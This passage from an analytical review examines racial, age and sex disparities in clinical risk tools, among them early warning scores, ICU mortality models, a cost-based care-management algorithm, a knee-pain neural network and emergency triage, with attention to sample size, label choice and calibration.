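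These results cover only the ranking of patients by risk. Churpek and colleagues do not report sensitivity, false alarms or calibration by group. The outcome also depends partly on doctors' decisions, because it counts transfers to intensive care, which outnumbered deaths by more than two to one. If doctors are slow to transfer patients from some group, the outcome label will be faulty for that group, and these results will not show it.

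Older patients are often hard to rank by risk with either kind of tool. *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality*, a review of studies of patients with infections, found that NEWS had a C statistic of 0.63 in patients aged 70 or over and 0.72 in younger patients. A machine-learning model for intensive care in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) scored 0.95 in patients under 50 and 0.85 in those aged 80 or over. The paper's audit also flagged the model for recalibration in Black patients, but did not compare it with a simple score.

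### Missed deaths in intensive care

*A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* (Allen, Mataraso and colleagues, 2020) compared error rates by race, using the records of 28,460 intensive care patients at one US hospital, 18% of them nonwhite. It tested a boosted-tree model, which used age and 13 common measurements such as blood pressure and creatinine, against MEWS and two intensive care scores, SAPS II (the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, with 17 inputs) and APACHE.

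To make the model fairer, they weighted each patient in the training data. Within each age band, they calculated how common each combination of race and survival would be if the two were unrelated, then divided that by how common it actually was. For example, if 10% of an age band was nonwhite and 20% of the band died, 2% of the band would be expected to be nonwhite patients who died. If the actual figure was 1%, each of those patients got a weight of 2.

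| Tool | Deaths caught | Survivors correctly not flagged | Racial gap in missed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 75% | 66% | 1.6 points |
| APACHE | 68% | 60% | 1.9 points |
| SAPS II | 67% | 51% | 3.8 points |
| MEWS | 52% | 58% | 7.4 points |

The gaps for SAPS II and MEWS were statistically significant, and the other two were not. The paper's main results do not show which group had more missed deaths, but the totals imply that the model caught a larger share of deaths among nonwhite patients than either score did. It caught 74% or 76% of those deaths, depending on the direction of the gap, compared with 64% or 71% for SAPS II and 46% or 59% for MEWS. In this study, the model did better than both scores for each group and had a smaller gap than either.

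Allen and colleagues overstate their result when they call their model unbiased. With about 1,300 deaths among nonwhite patients, the 95% interval for the model's gap in missed deaths runs from roughly 1 point in one direction to 4 points in the other, which includes the 3.8 points that they count as bias in SAPS II. They did not test whether the model's gap was significantly smaller than SAPS II's. A small gap in missed deaths also does not rule out other errors, since Sarkar and colleagues found that a later version of APACHE overestimated risk most for Black patients.

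The weighting made less difference than the paper's title suggests. Without it, the model's gap was 2.3 points, still well below those of SAPS II and MEWS. Some of the researchers worked for Dascena, a company that develops medical algorithms, and the older scores performed suspiciously badly in their study. SAPS II had a C statistic of 0.66, but another team measured 0.795 in the same database. The two teams selected patients differently, and Allen and colleagues gave no points for missing measurements, which could have lowered the scores of some very sick patients.

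### When the older score is more even

That other team was Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023). *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* describes an algorithm that designs point scores. It searches for the inputs, cutoffs and whole-number points that best predict death, within a limit on the number of inputs. A doctor can add up the points by hand on a card, so machine learning here produces a simple risk score.

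Zhu and colleagues built their scores from one hospital's records and tested them on a large database from many US hospitals. One of their scores, with 15 inputs, compares with SAPS II as follows:

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| C statistic, SAPS II | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| C statistic, new score | 0.846 | 0.854 |
| Calibration ratio, SAPS II | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Calibration ratio, new score | 1.03 | 0.96 |

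The new score ranked White patients slightly better than SAPS II did but Black patients no better, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.003 to 0.008. The main results have no confidence intervals, and differences this small could be due to chance. SAPS II was also more evenly calibrated. Its calibration ratio was 3% higher for Black than for White patients, compared with 7% for the new score.

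But SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred in each group, while the new score's predictions were within about 4% of the actual number. Halving every SAPS II estimate would bring its ratios to 1.00 and 0.97, though errors could remain at particular levels of risk. A hospital that already uses SAPS II could therefore get most of the improvement in average calibration without a new score.

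In *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, boosted trees had the best overall performance, but their sensitivity for Black children was 0, so they missed every Black child in the test data who had a mental health problem. Logistic regression balanced sensitivity and specificity better. The trees had low sensitivity for every ethnic group, so a lower threshold for flagging children might have helped. Both models were more sensitive for boys than for girls.

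### A gap of 26 points that was not significant

Small samples can hide inequity in a machine-learning model just as they can in a simple score. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts sudden deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model, P-WIN, uses 550 inputs and updates its estimate every 30 minutes. They ran it at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026 without showing its alerts to staff.

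The 1,005 patients had 99 events, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned intubation. P-WIN predicted 73% of these events one to 24 hours ahead. The hospital's existing rule-based tool predicted 39%, and twice-daily staff meetings identified 23%.

P-WIN's sensitivity was 0.83 for White patients (95% interval 0.72 to 0.93) and 0.57 for Black patients (0.33 to 0.81). The P value for the difference was .07, and Tweedy and colleagues write that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". They also acknowledge that some groups had too few events for a firm conclusion, and only 15 Black patients had an event. The intervals suggest that the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 50 percentage points.

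Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of patients an audit needs. For two groups with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and equal numbers of events, it becomes

events needed in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap between sensitivities of 0.83 and 0.57 therefore requires 45 events in each group. The width of the published interval suggests that P-WIN's test included about 20 events among Black patients, which would give it only about an even chance of detecting a gap that large.

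| Sensitivity in the two groups | Events needed in each group | Time needed at about 20 events every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 and 0.57 | 45 | 7 months |
| 0.83 and 0.73 | 265 | 3 years |
| 0.83 and 0.78 | 980 | 12 years |

These numbers are too low if one child can have several events, as happened here, because two events in the same child provide less information than two events in different children. A single hospital may never collect enough events to detect a five-point gap, and would need to pool its data with other hospitals.

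*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, a group may be too small for any gap to reach statistical significance. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on artificial data and warn that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor checked the wrong inputs, or the group was too small.

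As one remedy, Singh and colleagues suggest that developers who audit their own models could start by assuming the model is unfair, then try to reject that assumption. They would choose the largest gap they could tolerate, say 10 points, and call the model fair only if the data ruled out anything larger. P-WIN would fail that test by a wide margin, although more data might show that its true gap is small.

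Even if the 26-point gap is real, P-WIN could be an improvement for Black children. It detected 57% of their events, while the rule-based tool detected 39% of events among all children. But the article reports sensitivity by race only for P-WIN, so it does not show whether Black children would benefit from the change or whether the older tool had a racial gap too.

Very large samples, by contrast, can make negligible differences statistically significant. In the eCARTv5 study, the intervals for the C statistic do not overlap between Black patients (0.830 to 0.832) and White patients (0.833 to 0.834), yet a difference of 0.002 hardly matters on a ward. An auditor who looked only for statistical significance would report a racial disparity in eCARTv5 and none in P-WIN.

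## Two learned models with opposite effects on racial disparity

The ward comparisons tested each tool against a recorded outcome, such as death or transfer to intensive care, mostly without examining whether that was the right thing to predict. Two studies of learned models show how much that choice can affect racial disparity. Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both, and Mullainathan also co-wrote the theorems on simplicity with Kleinberg. In one, a commercial model gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick White patients. In the other, a neural network's readings of knee X-rays accounted for much more of a racial gap in pain than the traditional grade did.

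### Extra care for the costliest patients

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose which patients to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the US each year.

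The software uses one year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next year. It does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

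The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to the patients' health and costs in the year the software was predicting. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts include only diagnosed conditions, but test results showed the same pattern. Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure than White patients with the same score. Earlier research links a blood sugar difference of the size found here to a 30% difference in mortality.

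Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on access by simulating a different list. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model would probably change the list less, because the simulation moved only White patients out and only Black patients in, leaving even very sick White patients below the cut-off.

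### Accurate about cost

An auditor who ran only the usual calibration check, which compares predictions with the label (here, cost), would have found almost nothing wrong with the score. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%.

The bias arose because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients' costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices.

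If the same illness leads to less spending on one group, an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill that group is. A more flexible model would not fix this and might reproduce the spending gap more accurately. The theorem that simplification harms equity does not apply here, because it assumes a correct label.

### The same method with three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, without race, and changed only the label. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

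| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the selected patients' share of all spending was about a quarter smaller. That is a loss if the programme is meant to save money, and predicting cost is then a reasonable choice, but the evidence suggests that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall costs. The industry treated predicting cost as reasonable, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used tools measured accuracy by cost.

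None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. The researchers, like the industry, assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. That is plausible, but better-coordinated care may not help some very sick patients.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected the score. Of the patients who did enrol, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted conditions at each level of the score would have produced 26.9%. These figures barely support Obermeyer and colleagues' claim that doctors redressed a small part of the bias. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the figures don't isolate the effect of doctors' judgement.

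### After the audit

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. With the same inputs and training process, a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then began working together, unpaid, to put a better label into a future version. The 84% reduction comes from stored records, so it does not show that any patient gained a place.

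As another remedy, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend causal models in *The long road to fairer algorithms*. These models set out how one thing affects another, so a developer would have to write down how race affects access to care, and how access affects cost, before using cost to stand for need. Doing so might have exposed the problem earlier, but it requires assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm. Developers can also drop misleading inputs, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did in their smaller cost model.

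### Would a simple score have done better?

The commercial tool may not count as machine learning. Kusner and Loftus use it as an example of what machine learning can do, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe its inputs and label, not its mathematical form. It could be a very large regression, though it has far too many inputs to be a simple risk score.

A simple rule with one input could have the same fault. Suppose a hospital enrols everyone whose care cost at least $8,000 last year, and care costs $2,000 per chronic condition for White patients and $1,500 for Black patients. A White patient would qualify with four conditions, but a Black patient would need six.

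However, some simple scores would avoid this fault. If a score's only input is the number of chronic conditions, two patients with the same number get the same score, even if the developer fitted its weight to cost. If each condition has its own weight, part of the fault could return, because an illness common among people who get little treatment would appear to cost little and so add few points. A short list of inputs can protect patients from a bad label, but only if neither the inputs nor their weights are distorted in the same way.

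The audit also required data that outsiders seldom get. Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so researchers have to infer how they work from the results. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the label and data on the patients' later health, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. An auditor of a published score has the formula, but auditing even a simple score for this kind of fault requires a second measure of need to compare with the label. The industry openly predicted cost, so the fault was visible in one sense, but measuring its effect on patients required linked health records.

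### Grading a painful knee

The second model predicted an outcome that patients reported themselves. Doctors commonly judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis by the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a simple score from 0 to 4. A radiologist assigns the grade by judging signs on an X-ray, such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint, and a grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. Researchers developed the score decades ago in white British populations. Guidelines for knee replacement require only some visible damage, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery.

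Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. They may have damage that the grade misses, or something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse. Emma Pierson and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in a 2021 study, which is the main example in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022).

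Pierson's team used X-rays from 4,172 people in a US study of knee osteoarthritis. Participants had rated their pain on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this score from the X-ray alone. As a secondary task, the network had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, which made it more likely to use medically relevant parts of the image. The team trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

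They then fitted a regression of the form

pain score = a + b × (1 if Black, 0 if not) + c × severity

Here b is the racial gap in pain among people with equally severe disease. The researchers estimated b twice, once using the traditional grade to measure severity and once using the network's prediction, and did the same for the income and education gaps. The gaps below are in points on the pain scale.

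| Gap between | Before adjustment | Adjusted for the traditional grade | Adjusted for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% explained) | 6.1 (43% explained) |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| People without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The 43% figure has a 95% interval of 33% to 56%. Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network's prediction accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between observations, and the grade accounted for 10%. A measure can explain much of the difference between two averages and still leave most individual differences unexplained.

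The researchers also simulated a rule that required both severe pain and severe disease for surgery. Under the traditional grade, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When the network's prediction replaced the grade, 22% did, although the total number of knees rated severe stayed the same. Black patients in the study had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than others and about twice the odds of taking opioids, so the change could matter. But the researchers call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decided.

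### What it means to explain a gap

"Explain" is used here in the statistical sense, meaning that the gap gets smaller when the regression compares people with similar predictions. Predicting pain from an image of the knee does not quite establish that the pain is in the knee, although slides on the study published by the National Academies include the argument that it does. Years of heavy physical work could leave marks on the joint and also cause pain in other ways. Stanford HAI describes the team as setting out to answer the question "definitively", but the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network used.

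The network might also have picked up signs of race from the X-rays. A network that detected only race would explain none of the gap, because the regression already includes race. But one that used both race and knee damage could exaggerate how much of the gap the damage explains. Suppose Black patients' knees were worse by enough to add two points of pain, and the network added another three points to its prediction whenever an X-ray seemed to come from a Black patient. If its predictions otherwise matched reported pain, adjusting for them would shrink the gap by five points, though only two came from knee damage.

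Pierson's team found that the network still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and that it predicted pain better than the traditional grade within every group. These results rule out a network that only recognises race, but not the mixed case above.

More reassuringly, when the team retrained the network without any Black patients, it explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or about a fifth of the gap. This version could hardly have learned directly that Black patients report more pain. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers attribute the improvement to diversity, which is plausible because a network cannot learn from kinds of damage that are missing from its training data, but part of the improvement could also come from a learned association with race.

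Grote and Keeling object that the study does not give a causal explanation for why the extra pain would come from the knee. If stress or hard physical work causes it, more surgery could do harm, and the pain would probably return. They also suggest that a better grading standard might be simpler than an algorithm. No trial had shown that the benefit of knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks. This weakens the case for using either the new measure or the old grade to choose patients.

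The result also needs confirmation in other patients. The team trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. This check is useful but limited, because all five sites belonged to one research project and used the same X-ray protocol.

*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from a different source, the records of a large US health system. The researchers used a clustering method to sort 20,030 patients into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the group whose pain was high for the amount of visible damage, and 29% of the group with the most visible damage. Patients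 in the first group were slower to get a knee replacement, even after adjustment for pain and grade. These results support the claim that pain and the traditional grade diverge more often in Black patients. However, the researchers did not train a model to predict pain from the images, so the study is not a replication and cannot show whether the cause lies in the knee.

### Fair decisions from an uneven algorithm

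Grote and Keeling ask whether a hospital may use an algorithm that works better for a disadvantaged group, which they call an "affirmative algorithm". They assume that the knee network is more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. Such an algorithm would fail the usual fairness tests, but they argue that this need not matter, because a clinician using the algorithm makes the final decision, and that decision is what affects patients.

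In their example, a clinician is right about 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and the algorithm is right about 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. They consider several ways of combining the two:

- If the clinician and the algorithm average their judgements, accuracy is about 80% for both groups. This is equal, but white patients do worse than with the clinician alone.
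- If the algorithm assesses Black patients and the clinician assesses white patients, accuracy is 90% for both. Grote and Keeling reject this because it would be degrading to send only one group to a machine.
- If the clinician defers to the algorithm only when the clinician is unsure and the algorithm is confident, accuracy could also reach about 90% for both.

The last option is the most attractive, but it depends on clinicians knowing when to be unsure, and a clinician who underrates Black patients' pain may do so confidently. Grote and Keeling cite research in which inexperienced clinicians relied too much on algorithms, while experts tended to stick to their own diagnoses. They also want clinicians to keep assessing some Black patients themselves, under supervision, so that using the algorithm does not leave the clinicians' own bias in place.

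Grote and Keeling are right that the final decision is what should be fair, but it is less clear that clinicians will correct an uneven algorithm in practice. In the care-management programme, doctors could have enrolled the sicker patients within each band of scores, but the results were almost the same as if they had chosen at random. Grote and Keeling call for field trials, perhaps randomised ones, before hospitals use such tools.

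### The label and the form of the model

Each model's prediction target influenced racial disparity more than its complexity did. The care-management experiments are the clearest evidence, because with the same inputs and training method, the Black share of the top group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% depending on the target.

The knee study supports the same conclusion. To check their method, Pierson's team trained a network of the same design to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade instead of pain. Its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in radiologists' grades. A hospital that installed this network would have a sophisticated model that still missed most of what the old grade misses.

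But a good label was not enough by itself. The researchers also fitted the traditional grade to reported pain, in effect creating a simple five-level score with the new label, and it explained only 9% of the racial gap. The grade lacked the information that mattered. Rounding the network's prediction to five levels made little difference, so the grade's small number of levels was not the problem. The network also predicted pain just as strongly after the researchers controlled for all 19 features that radiologists had recorded. Its flexible form therefore helped it extract information from the image that no existing score contained.

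### A diabetes model that did worse in older people

Flexible models can also fail a group badly. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees to identify people with diabetes without a blood test, using eight inputs that included age, body mass index, smoking and physical activity. They trained the model on 15,685 participants in a US health survey and tested it on 1,285,783 respondents to a separate telephone survey.

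The C statistic fell from 0.794 in the first survey to 0.717 in the second. In the telephone survey, it was 0.742 for people aged 18 to 39 and 0.728 for those aged 40 to 59, but only 0.607 for those aged 60 or over. The model was therefore worst at ranking people by risk in the age group most likely to have diabetes.

The study does not show that a simple score would have done better. Logistic regression with the same inputs had a C statistic of 0.776 in the first survey, slightly below the boosted trees, but Pall and colleagues report results by age group for the trees alone. Age was the model's most important input, and it may be less useful for distinguishing among people over 60. A regression would have the same difficulty. The researchers also could not properly audit the model by race, because 44% of the telephone records did not include it.

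The two surveys also measured some things differently. About 25% of people in the first survey counted as physically active, compared with 76% in the second, so physical activity, one of the strongest predictors, no longer meant the same thing. The diabetes label also changed. The first survey counted people as having diabetes if a blood test showed it, even if no doctor had diagnosed them, while the telephone survey counted only people who reported a diagnosis. If the model correctly flagged a 70-year-old with undiagnosed diabetes, that counted as a false alarm in the telephone survey data.

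## Clinical judgement in heart attack testing and emergency triage

Many hospital decisions ultimately rest on a clinician's judgement, as when a doctor decides that one patient looks ill enough for a heart test or a nurse decides that another can wait. Carruthers and colleagues want these intuitive decisions checked for equity too. This is harder than checking a score, because nobody can run a doctor's intuition on past records and count the mistakes.

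### Too many heart tests and too few

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied which patients doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery during 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. The tests were stress tests, which monitor the heart while it works hard, and catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and can open a blockage with a metal tube called a stent. A missed blockage can kill, but the tests cost thousands of dollars, and catheterization can cause a stroke or kidney failure. Doctors ordered tests in 2.9% of visits. About 15% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

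The researchers combined boosted trees with a penalised regression and trained the combined model on three-quarters of the patients. It predicted whether a test would be positive, using 16,405 inputs available when the patient arrived, including earlier diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom. The researchers then sorted the remaining patients by predicted risk. The fifths in this table contain equal numbers of tested patients, so the highest fifth contains far fewer than a fifth of all patients.

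| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life gained | Share of patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Sixty-two percent of the tests exceeded a common spending limit of $150,000 per year of life gained. The average was $89,714, so checking only the average would have missed the problem. This half of the argument is fairly secure because all these patients had a test and a result.

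Undertesting is harder to prove. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients at the highest predicted risk, but they may have had good reasons for not testing the rest.

### Patients without a test result

This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for patients whom somebody chose to test or treat. That choice depends partly on things missing from the data, such as how the patient looks. If doctors skip patients who look well, a model trained on tested patients will overestimate the risk of the untested ones. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this implausible. When they added electrocardiogram (ECG) readings, which the doctors had seen but the original model lacked, predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk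 untested patients with an ECG.

They therefore used the model only to choose which patients to study, then checked what happened to them. Of all eligible untested patients, 1.1% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days. Widely used clinical rules suggest considering a test when that risk reaches 2%. Among untested patients in the highest tenth of predicted risk, 15.6% had such an event, and in the next tenth 6.8% did. The highest group had only about 90 people, but the rate for the two groups together was still 8.3%.

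Some doctors might have recognised the danger but thought the patient too frail for treatment. In that case they would normally have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Yet high-risk patients who had neither a heart test nor an ECG had an event rate of 4.3%.

The other check used differences between shifts. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients arrive during shifts when doctors test 30% of them, and another 1,000 arrive during shifts when doctors test 10%. Patients do not choose their shift, so each group should contain the same mix of people who look well and people who look ill. If 50 die in the first group and 70 in the second, the doctors' private knowledge of individual patients cannot explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't require guessing what a test would have shown in untested patients.

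In the hospital data, which covered 3,951 shifts, arriving on a shift that tested more made no clear difference to health for patients in general. But for those at the highest predicted risk, arriving on the highest-testing shifts instead of the lowest cut mortality over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or a third.

The direction of that result is more believable than its size. In one comparison in the paper, the highest-testing tenth of shifts tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients and the lowest tenth tested 16.8%. If the drop in deaths is for the same comparison, about four in five of the extra tests would have had to save a life. Grouping the shifts differently gives a much wider gap, 32.3% against 5.8%, but that still implies one life saved for about every ten extra tests. Staff who test more may also be more attentive in other ways, or chance may have inflated the estimate.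 In the same regression, deaths among the lowest-risk patients appear slightly higher on high-testing shifts, which could be harm from needless tests or a sign that the shifts were not quite comparable. The method also cannot measure the effect of testing patients whom no shift would have tested.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found both kinds of error among 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, but they could not compare shifts using those records.

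### How simple is a doctor's picture of risk?

The researchers estimated how complicated the doctors' reasoning was by fitting a series of regressions to predict test results, each with more inputs than the last. The regression that best predicted results in new patients had 224 inputs, while the one whose estimates best matched the doctors' decisions about whom to test had only 49. The additional information in the longer regression helped predict who would test positive, but had no detectable relationship with whom the doctors tested.

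Doctors mostly gave the 49 inputs sensible weights, but they gave chest pain too much. Patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. In general, doctors gave too much weight to symptoms that fit the textbook picture of a heart attack and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. This resembles the stereotyping that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe in their theorems on simplicity, though the stereotype here is of a disease.

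The number 49 should not be taken literally, because the 49-input regression accounted for only about 11% of the variation in testing and doctors also relied on information missing from the data. Still, the median instrument that Obra and colleagues examined has five inputs. If a doctor's judgement resembles a formula with a few dozen inputs, it is simpler than a large machine-learning model but more complex than a typical score. The doctors could also look up chest pain scores, so their judgement was not entirely unaided.

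An additional analysis found that doctors tested women and older patients slightly more than their predicted risk warranted, and Hispanic patients slightly less. These comparisons depend on the label, which counted a test as positive only if the patient then got a stent or surgery. If cardiologists were less likely to treat women than men with the same blockage, the model would underestimate women's risk and make them look overtested. Event rates in untested patients and the comparison of shifts would be better evidence, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer do not break down their main results from either analysis by sex or race.

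### Five million triage decisions

Triage nurses leave a better record of their judgement. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which sorts arriving patients into levels from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Like a risk score, the index uses vital signs, but it also depends on the nurse's judgement of whether the situation is dangerous and how many kinds of tests and treatments the patient will need.

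*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage levels nurses assigned with the care patients later received in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California. The study counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if, for example, they later needed a ventilator or certain critical drugs. By its definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. They gave level 1 or 2 to only 66% of the patients who turned out to need critical care.

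The rates below come from the published counts. The relative risks compare under-triage with correct triage and are adjusted for age, vital signs, other illnesses, hospital and several other factors.

| Group | Under-triaged | Adjusted relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 1 (reference) |
| Black | 4.0% | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 1.01 |
| Asian | 3.1% | 1.01 |
| Men | 3.7% | 1 (reference) |
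| Women | 3.0% | 0.81 |
| English as main language | 3.3% | 1 (reference) |
| Another main language | 3.3% | 0.95 |

Black patients and men were clearly under-triaged more often. Sax and colleagues also list Hispanic patients in their discussion as having more mistriage, but their adjusted figures show no excess for this group.

These rates depend on both how often patients in a group are critically ill and how often nurses fail to notice. Suppose 60 of 1,000 men and 45 of 1,000 women are critically ill, and nurses miss a third of each. They will under-triage 20 men and 15 women, although they are equally good at spotting illness in both. Adjusting for vital signs and past diagnoses removes some of this difference, but not the part that comes from pain, confusion or anything else the records don't capture. A better measure would be the share of critically ill patients missed in each group,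 which Sax and colleagues report for everyone together but not by race or sex in their main results.

Later care is also an imperfect guide to how ill someone was on arrival. The definition of critical care includes injected psychiatric drugs. If staff are quicker to sedate Black men who seem agitated, those patients may count as under-triaged even when the nurse judged their illness correctly. And if doctors give a group less intensive care than it needs, the count will miss nurses' mistakes about that group.

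In Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Sax says she suspects that the subjective parts of the index contribute to the disparities. Under-triage rates varied threefold between hospitals using the same index, which suggests that something besides its written rules affects those rates. But the study did not test a more objective tool, and several of the objective scores examined so far have also had disparities.

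### Same symptom, different level

Another approach is to compare patients who arrive with the same complaint. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) does this for five symptoms in 249,829 visits to seven hospitals in the northeastern United States. Higher triage levels are less urgent. For chest pain, the average triage level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients. It was 2.62 for patients whose main language was not English and 2.59 for English speakers.

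White patients had a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients, and chest pain is more dangerous in older people. Among patients under 50, the gap in levels for chest pain shrank only slightly, to 0.06 for Black patients and 0.10 for Hispanic patients. Age differences within that group could still matter, and the researchers did not adjust for vital signs or other illnesses.

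Joseph and colleagues also measured how much work doctors then did, using the units by which US doctors bill for their effort. For chest pain, doctors did 22% more work for Black patients than for White patients, and 18% more for patients whose main language was not English than for English speakers. If nurses had given these patients less urgent levels because they were less ill, one might expect doctors to have done less for them. But the researchers acknowledge that doctors may order extra tests when they cannot easily talk to a patient. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that doctors did more work for White patients, so the measure may not be a reliable guide to illness.

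Statistical adjustment can widen a gap. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied 74,564 visits by children with behavioural or mental health problems in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*. Before adjustment, nurses under-triaged similar shares of Hispanic (8.1%), Black (8.3%) and White (8.5%) children. After adjustment, the odds of under-triage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children, according to *mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, a post on the emergency medicine blog ALiEM. This could happen if, for example, Hispanic children mostly went to hospitals that under-triage few children, but were under-triaged more often than other children at the same hospital. There was a gap by language even before adjustment, with nurses under-triaging 10.4% of children whose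 families preferred Spanish and 8.3% of those whose families preferred English.

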